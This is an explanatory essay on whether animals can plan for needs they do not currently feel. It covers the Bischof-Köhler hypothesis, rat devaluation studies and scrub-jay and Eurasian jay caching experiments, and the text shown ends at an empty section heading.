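# Planning for future needs that are not felt now: jays, apes and what they show about goal-directed agents

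## What does it mean to plan for a need one does not have now?

A person who has just eaten a large lunch can still shop sensibly for supper. They are not hungry, but they know they will be by evening. People do this so routinely that it hardly seems like an ability. Comparative psychologists, who study how minds differ between species, disagree about whether any other animal can act for a future need that it does not have now.

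The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler raised a form of the question in his work on chimpanzees, published in 1917. The psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler turned it into an explicit hypothesis in the 1970s and 1980s. Since 2006 researchers have tested it in experiments, chiefly with western scrub-jays, birds of the crow family that hide food and dig it up later, and with great apes, which can keep a tool until it becomes useful. They still disagree about the results, and much of the disagreement is about what an experiment would have to show.

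### Needs, goals and devalued food

A need, or drive, is an internal state such as hunger or thirst that makes certain outcomes valuable while it lasts. Water, for example, is worth far more to a thirsty animal than to one that has just drunk. Suddendorf and Corballis, in *Mental Time Travel and the Evolution of the Human Mind* (1997), borrow an account from Bischof in which only when an animal is thirsty does its perception narrow to signs of water; it then searches its memory and may work out a plan. They concede that nobody has defined "need" or "drive" clearly and that the discussion relies on common sense. This vagueness becomes a problem when what an animal "needs" is a tool.

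An action is goal-directed when the agent does it because they represent its outcome and value that outcome. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson, in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* (2006), illustrate the contrast with habit by retelling William James's story of someone who goes up to the bedroom to change for dinner and ends up in a nightgown, in bed. The surroundings triggered a well-practised routine unrelated to the goal of dressing for dinner.

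A habit and a goal-directed action can look identical. A rat may press a lever because it expects food, or because pressing has brought food in the past and the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. Psychologists distinguish the two using outcome devaluation. They lower the value of the outcome and check whether the animal immediately performs the action less, without new training.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran an early and much-cited version. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food, either sugar pellets or pellets of mixed composition, and received the other kind free, whatever they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and strictly alternated within each session in the other. Then, with no lever present, the experimenters let the rats eate one of the foods and made them ill with lithium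 chloride, which gave them an aversion to it. One group acquired an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the other to the free food. Finally the rats got the lever back, but pressing it now delivered nothing. Rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food.

Because no pellets arrived during the test, the rats could not learn then that pressing the lever produced something disgusting. They had to combine two things learned on separate occasions, that the lever produces this pellet and that this pellet is now disgusting. A rat acting only from habit would have pressed as before, because nothing had ever happened at the lever to make pressing worse. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, since the comparison rats had been just as ill and had also developed an aversion to a food. Adams and Dickinson confirmed afterwards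 that the two aversions were of comparable strength.

So at least some animals act on an expected outcome. But the rat expects the pellet only a few seconds ahead, and it is guided by how much it values the pellet at that moment. The experiment doesn't require the rat to consider how much it will value the pellet tomorrow.

A rat may not even know automatically what a food is worth once its own state has changed. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe an earlier experiment in which rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to earn food pellets. When the experimenters fed the rats full on their ordinary diet, the rats cut back on the second action but kept up the first. The first action declined only in rats that had eaten the pellets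 while full. Balleine and other psychologists call this incentive learning, in which the animal learns what a food is worth in a given state by tasting it, and actions further from the food depend on that learning. The same pattern appeared in the paper's new experiments, where illness rather than a full stomach had spoiled the reward.

Not everyone accepts that the tasting is necessary. Balleine and colleagues report that Robert Rescorla found rats cut back on an action after a single pairing of its reward with illness, without tasting the reward again. They reply that in Rescorla's apparatus no further step came between the action and the food, and that a change in the food's value directly affects actions that close to it. If they are right, a rat has something like a record, built from its own meals, of what a food is worth when the rat is hungry and when it is full. Shopping for food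 after lunch also requires using the hungry value while full, and whether a rat can do that is a separate question.

### Serving the future without planning for it

Much of what animals do benefits them weeks or months later. Some German populations of the blackcap, a small warbler, fly southwest towards Africa for the winter, while others fly west to Britain. Clayton and colleagues recount that when researchers bred birds from these populations in captivity, the young took the same direction as their genetic parents wherever they were raised, which shows that they inherit it. Hibernating mammals prepare for their first winter, so they cannot be relying on memories of winter. Their ancestors prepared, survived and passed on the behaviour, and no individual has to foresee the need for it.

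Suddendorf and Busby, in *Mental time travel in animals?* (2003), use the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's distinction between what a behaviour is for and what causes it. Preparing for winter and building a nest serve future needs, but the cause may still be an inherited response to shortening days, a hormone, or anything else that operates in the present.

Hiding food resembles shopping much more closely, but the mere fact that a scrub-jay does it is no evidence that the bird has a future meal in mind. Suddendorf and Busby describe how very young jays place food in spots around them, which only gradually turns into proper hiding. The young birds also hide useless things such as stones. They begin to recover what they have hidden later still, and a bird that has never recovered anything cannot be hiding things because it remembers how useful they were afterwards. Clayton and colleagues note that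 adult jays also cache stones when they have no suitable food, and take this as a sign of an innate, rather compulsive motivation. They also argue that experience shapes what adults store, which is compatible with an inborn urge to store something.

Sophisticated behaviour is also a poor guide to whether an animal is planning. Grey squirrels bite out the seeds of white-oak acorns before burying them, which stops the acorns from germinating, and leave red-oak acorns alone. Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, list this among many ways in which hoarders reduce their losses, and doubt that such tricks differ in kind from storing energy as body fat. They also cite a more telling experiment, in which rats in a maze kept hiding food at places where the experimenters repeatedly spoiled or removed it, yet avoided those places when they came to collect. The rats had learned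 which places were bad but did not use this knowledge when choosing where to hide food, the only point at which it could have prevented the loss.

Learned behavior can resemble planning as closely as instinctive behavior can. An animal may carry food to a certain place only because doing so has led to a reward before. Models of reward learning make this explanation precise.

### The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

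To reach bananas, Köhler's most famous chimpanzee, Sultan, had to think of an arrangement he could not yet see. Köhler accepted that Sultan's solutions showed insight but thought the insight was limited, because Sultan was hungry for bananas throughout and imagined the future only to satisfy that hunger.

Norbert Bischof (1978, 1985) and Doris Bischof-Köhler (1985) made the limit explicit. In the opening chapter of *Emotion und Reflexivität* (edited by Eckensberger and Lantermann, 1985), Bischof-Köhler starts by asking how human motivation could have evolved from that of apes in as few steps as possible, which helps explain the form of the hypothesis. Humans could have acquired new drives, or they could have kept the drives of other primates and embedded them in new cognitive structures. For the sake of parsimony, she pursues the second possibility as far as it will go. One of the new abilities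 she discusses is a grasp of the dimension of time. On this view, people get hungry much as chimpanzees do, but they can also take into account hunger they do not yet feel.

In 1997, Suddendorf and Corballis stated the idea for English-speaking readers and named it the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis to credit all three predecessors. The hypothesis is that only humans can anticipate a need or drive they will have later, while every other animal lives in a present limited by its current motivation. In their example, a lion with a full belly is no threat to nearby zebras, but a human with a full belly may well be.

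The hypothesis allows for considerable forethought. Around 1970, the researcher Döhl tested a chimpanzee called Julia, who had to choose between two keys. Each key opened a box containing another key, and so on, until a last box that held either food or nothing. The arrangement changed on every trial, so she could not learn a fixed chain of choices, and she looked as many as five steps ahead before making the first. Chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania trim sticks for termite fishing at a site that is out of sight, and chimpanzees elsewhere carry stones a long way to where they crack nuts. These cases are consistent with the hypothesis because the animal may already have the appetite that its plan serves when it starts planning. Bischof described what such an animal imagines as "the resonance of current needs in a future environment". In his view, evolution progressively widened the gap between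 drive and action, so that great apes can put off satisfying a drive and plan for it, but only if they already have that drive.

When Suddendorf and Corballis wrote in 1997, there was little evidence beyond anecdotes. Suddendorf and Busby later used one about cebus monkeys that received biscuits once a day, ate until they were full and threw the rest out of the cage, then were hungry again some hours later. The story fits the hypothesis but does not test it. Monkeys that can count on more biscuits tomorrow lose only a few hours' comfort by throwing some away, and nobody had set up conditions in which saving food would clearly benefit them. The primatologist Frans de Waal described a possible counterexample. On a cold November morning at Arnhem Zoo, a chimpanzee called Franje gathered all the straw from her indoor cage and took it outside to make a warm nest, before she could have felt how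 cold it was there. Suddendorf and Corballis found this suggestive but too thinly described to refute the hypothesis. Suddendorf had also surveyed 73 primatologists, comparative psychologists and members of ape-language projects. Five sent observations that they thought might contradict the hypothesis, but he judged none to be a clear case, such as an ape that kept carrying or improving a tool after satisfying the need it served. The lack of clear cases supports the hypothesis only weakly, because people who were not looking for such behaviour could easily have missed it.

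The hypothesis has a strong and a weaker version, and it matters which one an experiment is meant to challenge. In the strong version, only humans act for a need they do not have now. Suddendorf and Corballis admit in their 2007 paper that on the surface this cannot be correct, since many species store food for later. They therefore restrict the claim to flexible, non-instinctive behaviour that an individual devises in its own circumstances, so a squirrel burying acorns is not a counterexample.

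The restriction is reasonable, since the idea was always about what animals can anticipate, not what their behaviour happens to achieve. But it depends heavily on what counts as "instinctive". In the same paper, Suddendorf and Corballis sketch an experiment in which jays learn that they must sometimes wait at least a day before recovering what they hide, to see whether they would then store nuts, which keep, instead of worms, which rot. They say in advance that success would not settle the matter, because jays might manage it through predispositions and special learning mechanisms that evolved for food-storing. Someone who credits jays with foresight can fairly ask what a food-storing bird would have to do to count. The consistent answer is that it would have to show the same ability outside food-storing, a demanding standard that the best-studied species is badly placed to meet.

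Suddendorf and Corballis suspect that this limit comes from a general difficulty in holding in mind a mental state that conflicts with the present one. Three-year-olds who open a sweet box and find pencils inside often say they had expected pencils all along. For a related reason, a sated animal might fail to imagine its later hunger. This is a conjecture by analogy with child development, and the hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is wrong.

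### Three achievements that are easily confused

Researchers use "future planning" to mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another.

The least demanding kind of planning is acting now for a later reward that the animal already wants, as Julia did with her keys. This takes some ability to represent steps that are out of view, and often the restraint to pass up a smaller reward along the way. But the animal wants the later reward throughout, and that desire can drive the whole sequence.

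Acting for an absent need is different, because the present state doesn't help and may mislead. If the shopper went by appetite, they would buy nothing. Their reason for buying supper at two in the afternoon has to come from something other than how appealing food is to them then. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is about this ability to act for an absent need.

Imagining a future event is another distinct ability. Suddendorf and Corballis coined the term mental time travel for the capacity to relive past events in the mind and imagine future ones. Imagining future events is also called episodic foresight. Suddendorf, Addis and Corballis (2009), in *Mental time travel and the shaping of the human mind*, report that remembering episodes and simulating future ones share a core network in the brain. They distinguish episodic memory from semantic memory, which stores lasting facts. For example,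 an amnesic patient known as K.C. could still play chess and explain how a stalagmite differs from a stalactite, but could not recall a single event from his own life. Similarly, one can know that the sun will set this evening without picturing the sunset.

Animals cannot report whether they picture anything, so researchers speak instead of episodic-like memory. This is memory of what happened, where and when, as shown in the animal's behaviour, and the term implies nothing about conscious recollection. The standard example is again the scrub-jay. Jays prefer worms to peanuts, but birds that had learned that worms rot searched for their peanuts instead if they had hidden the worms more than five days earlier. Suddendorf and Busby object to reading much more into this. People know where and when they were born without remembering it, and a jay might likewise just know which of its stores are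 still good.

Acting for an absent need and imagining a future event can each occur without the other. The shopper may not picture supper at all and merely know that they are always hungry by seven. A hungry person can imagine this evening's dinner in vivid detail, but they already feel the need for it. An animal could therefore refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis without showing whether it travels mentally in time.

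### What a decisive test would require

Suddendorf and Corballis suggest making sure that an animal is no longer thirsty, for example, and then giving it a chance to secure a drink for a later situation that will make it thirsty. Success is good evidence of planning for a future need only if the experiment meets several conditions, and meeting some of them makes others harder to meet.

Present and future need must differ, because if the animal might already want the outcome, its behaviour shows no more than Julia's did. An experimenter cannot infer this difference from the feeding schedule alone, since an animal may still want some of a favourite food after a large meal. The best check is to offer the food or drink at the moment of choice and see whether the animal turns it down.

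The behaviour must not be innate. Suddendorf and Corballis would rule out instinct by using an action that is not typical of the species. But an animal is likely to perform best in circumstances that suit its natural behaviour, so a failure on such a test may mean only that it never understood the apparatus. Negative results therefore deserve less confidence than positive ones.

Past reward must also not have trained the behaviour, and this is the hardest condition to arrange. The animal has to know that it will be thirsty, and it can hardly know that unless it has been in the thirsty situation before. But if it took water along on those occasions, it has already been rewarded for doing so, and taking water may simply have become a habit. One solution is to have the animal learn the two relevant facts separately and then combine them, as Adams and Dickinson's rats had to. The animal could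 spend several evenings in a dry room without having had the chance to bring water. Then, one afternoon when it is not thirsty, it could be allowed to take a bottle with it for the first time. Only that first choice is sure to be untrained, because reward may have influenced the choice from the second trial onwards. A strict experiment therefore yields very few informative choices per animal, so experimenters are always tempted to add trials, which weakens the test.

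Kunčická, Krajčovič and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, think this problem may explain why there is no convincing planning task for rodents. Such tasks need extensive shaping, which means training an animal towards the desired behaviour in small rewarded steps. After that, it is hard to rule out learned association as the cause. They add that rodents may be too impulsive to show whatever planning ability they have.

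Lastly, the ability should carry over to other needs and settings. Any single success might come from a mechanism that evolved for just that situation. If the same animal passed versions of the test with hunger, thirst and temperature, in different places and over different intervals, it would become harder to believe that each success had its own special mechanism. Suddendorf and Corballis therefore expect the hypothesis to become gradually less tenable rather than to be refuted by one experiment. They say human children begin to anticipate future needs at around four.

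### The spoon test

In 2005 Endel Tulving, the psychologist who introduced the distinction between episodic and semantic memory, proposed the best-known test, called the spoon test. Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014), in *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*, count him among those who think mental time travel is unique to humans. The test is named after an Estonian tale in which a girl dreams of pudding but can't eat any because she has no spoon. The next time she goes to bed, she puts a spoon under her pillow in case the dream comes back. An animal passes the test if it obtains a tool in one place to use later in another. According to Kunčická and colleagues, Tulving required the animal to do this with a specific future need in mind and independently of any present cue or need.

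The tale meets several of the conditions. Nothing in the bedroom calls for a spoon, the girl has never earned pudding by taking cutlery to bed, and no instinct is at work. But the tale does not establish that her need is absent. She went without pudding in the dream, and very probably she would like some now. The spoon is an instrumental step, something she acquires only because it helps her reach a later goal, so having no use for it at bedtime does not mean she has no appetite for pudding then.

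Suddendorf and Corballis make this objection to experiments in which apes kept a tool that would later get them grapes. The experimenters did not control or manipulate the apes' appetite, and it is reasonable to assume that the apes wanted grapes the whole time. The hypothesis concerns needs that are internal states, such as hunger. A "need" for the tool is the lack of a useful object, which is not an internal state.

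Reviewers do not always distinguish the two. Kunčická and colleagues relay the view that the hardest part of this research is ensuring that the animal does not already want the reward. In the same passage, they write that spoon tests have produced convincing evidence of future planning in great apes and in birds of the crow family, and they present those studies as challenges to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Such studies may well show planning, but they challenge the hypothesis only if the experimenters removed the animal's present desire for the reward, which has to be checked for each study.

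An experimenter could easily fix the test by feeding the girl pudding at supper until she refuses more, then seeing whether she still takes the spoon to bed.

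## Do scrub-jays store food where they expect to go without breakfast?

Caroline Raby, D. M. Alexis, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton ran a hunger version of the thirst test sketched above, in which an animal gets to know a dry room before anyone offers it a bottle. They tested western scrub-jays at the University of Cambridge and published the results in 2007. Over six days, the jays learned that they would get breakfast in one room but not in another, and they could do nothing to change this. Then, one evening, the researchers gave them food they could hide and free access to both rooms.

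Scrub-jays store food anyway, so it means little that they hid some that evening. Raby and colleagues were interested in where they put it.

### Six mornings and one evening

Yong (2008), in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*, describes large cages with three rooms in a row, with both end rooms opening onto the middle one. Every evening the eight birds ate powdered pine nuts, then had nothing until morning. The experimenters then moved each bird to one of the end rooms for two hours. One end room always held food and the other never did. HeraldNet's *Jays bright enough for planning ahead* (2007) adds that each bird was alone in the room and that breakfast was ground pine nuts. Over six days, each bird spent three mornings in each end room. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), who later based their own experiment on this one, report in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian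 jays’ caching for the future* that after the two hours the birds could eat freely for the rest of the day.

The powder matters because jays cannot hide it. During those six days, no bird could store food in the room without breakfast and learn from experience how useful it would be there.

On the sixth evening the jays got whole pine nuts for the first time, along with sand-filled trays in both end rooms. *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) reports that they hid an average of 16.3 items in the no-breakfast room and 5.4 in the breakfast room (t = 3.01 with seven degrees of freedom, p = 0.02). They stored three times as many nuts in the room where they would be needed, though a sample of eight birds gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size. If the test compared the two counts bird by bird, as the seven degrees of freedom suggest, the 95% confidence interval for the difference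 runs from about 2 items to about 19.

Storing nuts in the room without breakfast made sense whichever room the birds woke up in, because a store would be superfluous in the breakfast room and very useful in the other. The result therefore concerns places more than dates. A bird that stored food for the next time it was in that room would behave exactly like one that stored it for tomorrow morning.

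### Why there was only one test

If the jays had been able to hide nuts every evening, the meals they found in the bare room the next morning could have trained them to store food there. According to the mnemonic association hypothesis, this could work over such a long delay because a bird recovering food remembers hiding it, and the outcome makes it more or less likely to do the same again. Amodio and colleagues point out that this cannot explain what Raby's jays did, because the birds had never hidden or recovered anything in those rooms before the test.

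Amodio and colleagues, who include Clayton, state that the jays could cache in the two compartments only once, and their whole argument against the mnemonic association hypothesis depends on this. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, describes the birds, probably by mistake, as hiding food every night, which would make the reward explanation possible again.

The single test cannot show what the jays had learned before the experiment. Adult birds that have hidden and recovered food for years may have learned a general habit of storing food where there is none. The experiment shows only that they had not been rewarded for doing so in this particular place. Even so, few animal studies of planning control for past reward as well.

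### Peanuts and kibble

Yong reports that Raby was not satisfied with the breakfast experiment, because the jays might simply have come to associate the bare room with hunger. After three mornings of hunger there, a bird could feel hungry, or behave as if it were, whenever it went back in. If hungry jays hide more food, it would then hide more in that room. Such a bird would be acting on a present need triggered by the room, which the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis allows, rather than anticipating a future one.

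The follow-up experiment therefore gave the birds breakfast in both rooms, always peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. Neither room was now associated with hunger, so hunger triggered by being in a room could no longer lead the birds to favour it. When the jays were later given both foods in a form they could hide, they tended to put peanuts in the kibble room and kibble in the peanut room. Yong describes them as arranging a varied breakfast for themselves.

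The two-food experiment rules out the association between room and hunger, which could explain the breakfast result, but it also removes most of the future need. A jay that woke up in the peanut room would get breakfast whatever it had done the evening before, and would lack only a change of food. Jays lose some of their appetite for a food they have just eaten while still wanting others (specific satiety), so after a while with only peanuts, a jay might well want kibble. That is a kind of future want, but a much weaker one than the hunger after a night without food that made the need clear in the breakfast experiment.

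### How hungry were the birds when they hid the food?

The breakfast experiment directly tests the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis only if the jays were not hungry on the test evening. Pendleton and Clayton write that the birds cached despite being sated. This is plausible because the birds had food all day except for the two hours in the morning. Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead* also reports that the experimenters let them eat pine nuts freely that evening.

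The jays were able to eat their fill, but they may not have done so. After days of powdered food, a jay given a bowl of whole pine nuts may well have wanted some. The case for satiety in this experiment seems to rest on the feeding schedule, not on any bird's refusal of nuts just before the choice. When Amodio and colleagues list the evidence that jays can store food contrary to their current appetite, they cite two other experiments that used specific satiety to control what the birds wanted, but not this one.

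A University of Cambridge press text, *New research shakes belief that forethought is unique to humans* (2007), argues that if the jays had cached because they were hungry at the time, they would not have discriminated between places or foods. This is a good argument against hunger as the explanation, because a bird was equally hungry that evening whichever tray it was standing over, so hunger alone cannot produce a ratio of three to one.

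The experiment doesn't show that the jays were acting for a hunger they did not yet feel. A slightly hungry jay that knew one of the rooms had no food could have stored some there because it already wanted food, just as the chimpanzee Julia worked through her boxes to reach food she already wanted. The experiment is therefore better at ruling out past reward as an explanation than at separating present from future need. The press text credits the birds with "a sophisticated concept of past, present and future", which is a lot to infer from where eight jays stored nuts.

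### Spreading food around without thinking of breakfast

A simpler explanation is that jays may just tend to hide a food in places where they have not come across it before, which would not require them to anticipate the future. Researchers call this the compensatory caching hypothesis, because the bird makes up for what a place has lacked so far. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested it to Dickinson, who described it in a 2011 book chapter.

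A tendency like this could easily have evolved, and it would benefit even a bird with no idea what tomorrow will be like. Amodio and colleagues cite observations of wild American crows that collected walnuts, never hid them near the trees they came from, and carried them as far as two kilometres away. Shettleworth argues that because some thieves raid only one kind of food, a bird will lose less to them if it scatters each kind as widely as possible.

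In the mechanism Amodio and colleagues propose, each location has a weight for each food, which measures how inclined the bird is to hide that food there. All the weights start equal. Whenever the bird comes across the food in a location, that location's weight for the food drops. When the bird hides the food, it favours locations with higher weights.

The hypothesis doesn't specify how far a weight drops, but made-up numbers can illustrate its effect. Suppose that both end rooms start with a weight of 1 for pine nuts, and that each breakfast of pine nuts in a room lowers that room's weight by 0.25. After three breakfasts, the breakfast room's weight is 0.25, while the bare room's is still 1. A bird that divides its nuts in proportion to the weights will put 80% of them in the bare room. The jays put about 75% there. The two percentages are close only because of the deduction chosen here,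 but any deduction would favour the bare room.

The same rule covers peanuts and kibble. Each food now has a weight for each room. In the peanut room, the weight for peanuts has dropped to 0.25 and the weight for kibble is still 1, while the reverse is true in the kibble room. So the bird stores peanuts in the kibble room and kibble in the peanut room, as the jays did in the experiment. The bird only needs to remember which food it has met in which room. It doesn't represent the next morning, its future hunger or even the fact that it will be back.

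Raby's design cannot separate this compensatory explanation from planning. Each room was the same on every visit, so the room that had lacked food in the past would also lack it in the future. A bird responding only to past shortages would therefore hide its nuts in the same place as a bird planning ahead. The compensatory behaviour need not be inborn. A jay might have learned over its life to spread food around, which would produce the same results.

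### Canada jays did the opposite

Canada jays live all year in the forests of northern North America and rely on stored food to survive the winter. In *No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021), Robert Martin and colleagues tested them with Raby's procedure, which had already worked with scrub-jays. The Canada jays cached food where it was usually available, the reverse of what the scrub-jays had done. Martin and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether complex cognition explains caching in jays at all.

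The Canada jays' result counts against both planning and the compensatory caching hypothesis, since both predict more food in the bare room. The jays behaved more like birds that take food in a place as a sign that the place is good. Whatever produced the scrub-jays' choice is not a rule that all jays share.

In the doctoral thesis *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin found that captive birds sought out conifers, which preserve food well, and changed how they protected their stores according to the risk of theft. They also adjusted what they stored to meet particular nutrient targets, but they did not plan for a shortage on a short time scale. A bird that stores food in autumn for the winter may have little use for a system that provides for tomorrow's breakfast, so the failure might reflect the time scale and not a general inability to plan. But the scrub-jays'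 success might equally reflect a habit suited to the way they live instead of foresight.

Reviewers have tended to report the two results together. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, says that scrub-jays planned in this way and Canada jays did not, and warns that researchers disagree a great deal about how to interpret such experiments.

### Setting planning against compensation

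To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter needs a place where food was scarce in the past but will be available next time, or the reverse. Amodio and colleagues devised a way to arrange this for Eurasian jays, a related species that lives largely on stored acorns in winter.

They used three compartments, and a bird could enter only one of them on any day. The compartments took turns in a three-day cycle, A, B, C, A, B, C, for nine days. What the bird found there followed a two-day cycle. In one version of the experiment it was powdered peanuts one day and powdered macadamia nuts the next. In the other version it was powdered food one day and an empty bowl the next. Because one cycle has an odd length and the other an even one, each compartment switched condition from one visit to the next. For a bird that started with food on day 1, the food-or-nothing version went like this:

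| Compartment | Visits | What the bird found | Next visit due | What the pattern predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | days 1, 4, 7 | food, nothing, food | day 10 | nothing |
| B | days 2, 5, 8 | nothing, food, nothing | day 11 | food |
| C | days 3, 6, 9 | food, nothing, food | day 12 | nothing |

About three hours after the ninth session, the bird could enter all three compartments and hide whole nuts in any of them. A compensating bird should favour B, where it had found food only once. A planning bird should favour A, where it would find no food the next day, or A and C if it was providing for all three coming visits. Birds that started with an empty bowl had the opposite pattern, so planners among them should favour B and compensators A and C. In the version with two kinds of nut, the same predictions applied to each kind separately.

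Amodio and colleagues then compared several statistical models. They treated each item a bird hid as a draw from a set of bins, one for each compartment (or each combination of compartment and food), with an unknown probability for each bin. Each model restricts those probabilities. In one model, for example, all compartments are equally likely. In the compensatory model for the birds in the table, B is at least as likely as either A or C. In the model for planning three visits ahead, B is no more likely than either.

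To score a model M, they averaged the probability of the observed counts n over all the values of the bin probabilities r that the model permits:

P(n | M) = ∫ P(n | r) P(r | M) dr

They gave all permitted values equal weight in advance. The averaging penalises needless flexibility, because a model that could accommodate almost any pattern gives each one little probability. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the model's posterior probability, which measures how well it does against the other models in the set, not how likely it is to be true in general.

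Six birds took the test in each version, five of them in both. In the version with two kinds of nut, the winning model had a posterior probability of 0.997. In this model, each bird had its own preference between peanuts and macadamias and ignored location. The planning model got at most 0.0014 and the compensation model 0.00001. Removing one bird, Lisbon, reverses the order of these two models, because Lisbon hid only seven items but put five macadamia nuts exactly where a planner should.

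Amodio and colleagues wondered whether two foods in three changing places had been too much for the jays to keep track of, so they preregistered the simpler food-or-nothing version and ran it the following year. The hypothesis that the jays spread their caches evenly over the three compartments again did best, with a posterior probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for compensation and 0.002 for planning. An even spread was therefore 4.5 times as probable as compensation, which is a modest margin, and about 360 times as probable as planning.

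### How much the Eurasian jays can settle

Amodio and colleagues acknowledge that six birds with one test each may be too few to detect anything except a very large effect, because the birds' caching varies so much. In the two-nut version, Quito hid nothing, Wellington hid one peanut, and Caracas hid 28 peanuts and no macadamias. In the food-or-nothing version, Wellington hid two items.

The schedule gives the two hypotheses opposite predictions, but it also makes the effect predicted by the compensatory one much smaller. Under the made-up rule used earlier, Raby's jays should have divided their nuts 80 to 20, because one room had provided food three times and the other never. In the table above, the difference is only between two encounters with food and one, so the weights are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5. A compensating bird with 22 nuts would put about nine in B and six in each of the others, which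 is hard to tell from an even split with one evening's data.

A planner, by contrast, has to notice from three visits to each compartment that the conditions alternate, and work out which condition comes next. The full pattern takes six days to repeat, so the birds saw it one and a half times. A bird might think ahead with a cruder forecast, such as "B usually has nothing", but it would then stock B and the analysis would count it as a compensator. The experiment therefore tests planning only in birds that have worked out the alternation.

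The birds also had much less reason to plan than Raby's. Amodio and colleagues removed their ordinary food for about an hour and a half beforehand, which made them mildly hungry. Each session lasted only 15 minutes, and the bird then returned to an aviary with plenty to eat. Raby's jays faced two hours without food after a whole night without any. Amodio and colleagues suggest that the short exposure may explain why their birds never learned what each place was like. It also matters for motivation, because a jay that foresaw 15 minutes without nuts might reasonably have done nothing about it.

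They also point out that their jays lived in a group and could see others using the same compartments, while Raby's lived in pairs and only the bird being tested had access to the rooms. Food that comes and goes every few days is also unlike anything a Eurasian jay would meet in an oak wood. But they note that neither hypothesis, as its supporters have stated it, limits how much a bird can keep track of. Anyone who blames the failure on memory load has to add such a limit to the hypothesis and specify it.

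The "uniform" result may also reflect a rule. In the food-or-nothing version, Caracas hid 22 items, divided 8, 7 and 7, and Quito hid 25, divided 9, 8 and 8, which are the most even splits possible. If each item had gone to a compartment at random, either bird would have produced a split that even only about one time in ten. Perhaps these jays were spreading their stores according to what they had just hidden in each compartment and ignoring what they had eaten there during the week. This is a guess from a few birds, made after seeing the data, but it would fit Shettleworth's point about thieves quite well.

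### Has anyone repeated the experiment with scrub-jays?

In 2021, Amodio and colleagues called for a direct replication in scrub-jays and a repeat of their own study in Eurasian jays. No direct replication in scrub-jays seems to have appeared by 2026. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, says that Raby's results did not replicate, but it is referring to the Canada jays.

A later study, *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (Thom and Clayton, 2014), did test whether scrub-jays take account of when they will get their food back. Eight birds hid mealworms in three trays, which were returned to them after one, 25 and 49 hours. Over eight rounds the birds developed no preference, and in the final three they hid about as many worms in the tray returned last as in the one returned first (p = 0.904). In another experiment,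 with a single tray, they hid about five worms on average whether it was due back in seven minutes or 26 hours.

Thom and Clayton caution that the birds may never have learned which tray came back when, or may have learned it and not cared. Indifference to the timing would not contradict the breakfast result, because a jay can know that a room is bare without knowing when it will return there. But it would not support the idea that scrub-jays were thinking specifically of the following morning. A replication could test this by varying when the birds return to the bare room, and could also settle the question of hunger by offering them pine nuts before bringing out the trays.

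## Has any animal acted for a need that differs from its present one?

The breakfast experiment left it unclear how hungry the jays were when they hid their nuts. In other experiments, researchers controlled appetite more directly by feeding an animal one food until it wanted little more of it, or by letting it drink and then making it wait for water. The animal therefore wanted something different when it chose than it would want later. Scrub-jays, Eurasian jays and squirrel monkeys all came to choose, at least to some extent, according to what they would want later. But they did so only after experiencing the consequences of earlier choices, so they may have learned from a reward instead of foreseeing a need.

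### How a meal changes what a jay hides

Experimenters can use specific satiety to lower an animal's appetite for one food while leaving its appetite for another largely intact. Clayton and colleagues summarise experiments from 1999 in which Clayton and Dickinson fed scrub-jays powdered peanuts or powdered dog kibble, then let them hide whole items of both foods. The jays then hid and ate less food overall, and especially less of the food they had just been fed. So a jay full of peanuts stores few peanuts, even though it may want them when it comes back.

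This link between hunger and hiding food is not obvious, because wild jays store most when food is plentiful. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, compared several simulated birds with the published results of five satiety experiments. Simulated birds whose caching followed their hunger matched the results clearly better than those whose caching ignored both what they had eaten and what they had hidden. A third kind lost the urge to hide a food as it hid more of it, whatever it had eaten. It matched one experiment better than the hunger version did, and two experiments worse.

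Jays seem to have separate drives to eat and to cache food, a distinction Thom and Clayton draw from the 1999 experiments. Birds that had eaten and hidden a food went on to hide less of it than birds that had only eaten it as powder. Letting birds hide stones while they ate the powder had much the same effect. The number of peanuts a jay hides is therefore an imperfect measure of how much it wants to eat peanuts, which is one reason to compare birds that have had the same opportunities to hide things.

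An experimenter also needs to know that a meal before recovery changes which stored food a jay wants. Clayton and Dickinson tested this by letting jays hide peanuts in one tray and kibble in another, then feeding them one of the two foods just before returning the trays. The experimenters had emptied both trays, so the birds could not find food that would guide their search. After eating one food, the jays searched more in the tray where they had hidden the other.

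A bird might do this simply because it associates each tray with a food, without expecting to find anything in particular. A second experiment set the association against the expectation. The jays hid three peanuts and three pieces of kibble in each of two trays, in separate halves. They then recovered the peanuts from one tray and the kibble from the other. By then the tray without peanuts had appeared together with peanuts six times, three when the bird hid them and three when it dug them up, while the tray that should still contain peanuts had done so only three times. After a meal of kibble, a bird guided by the number of pairings should have preferred the tray with six. The jays instead searched where peanuts should still have been. (The experimenters varied which food the birds ate before the test.)

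These jays seem to have acted on what they expected to get and how much they wanted it at the time, like the rats that pressed a lever less once its pellets disgusted them. But the food was only moments away, and the jays already had an appetite for it.

### Worms that would be no good later

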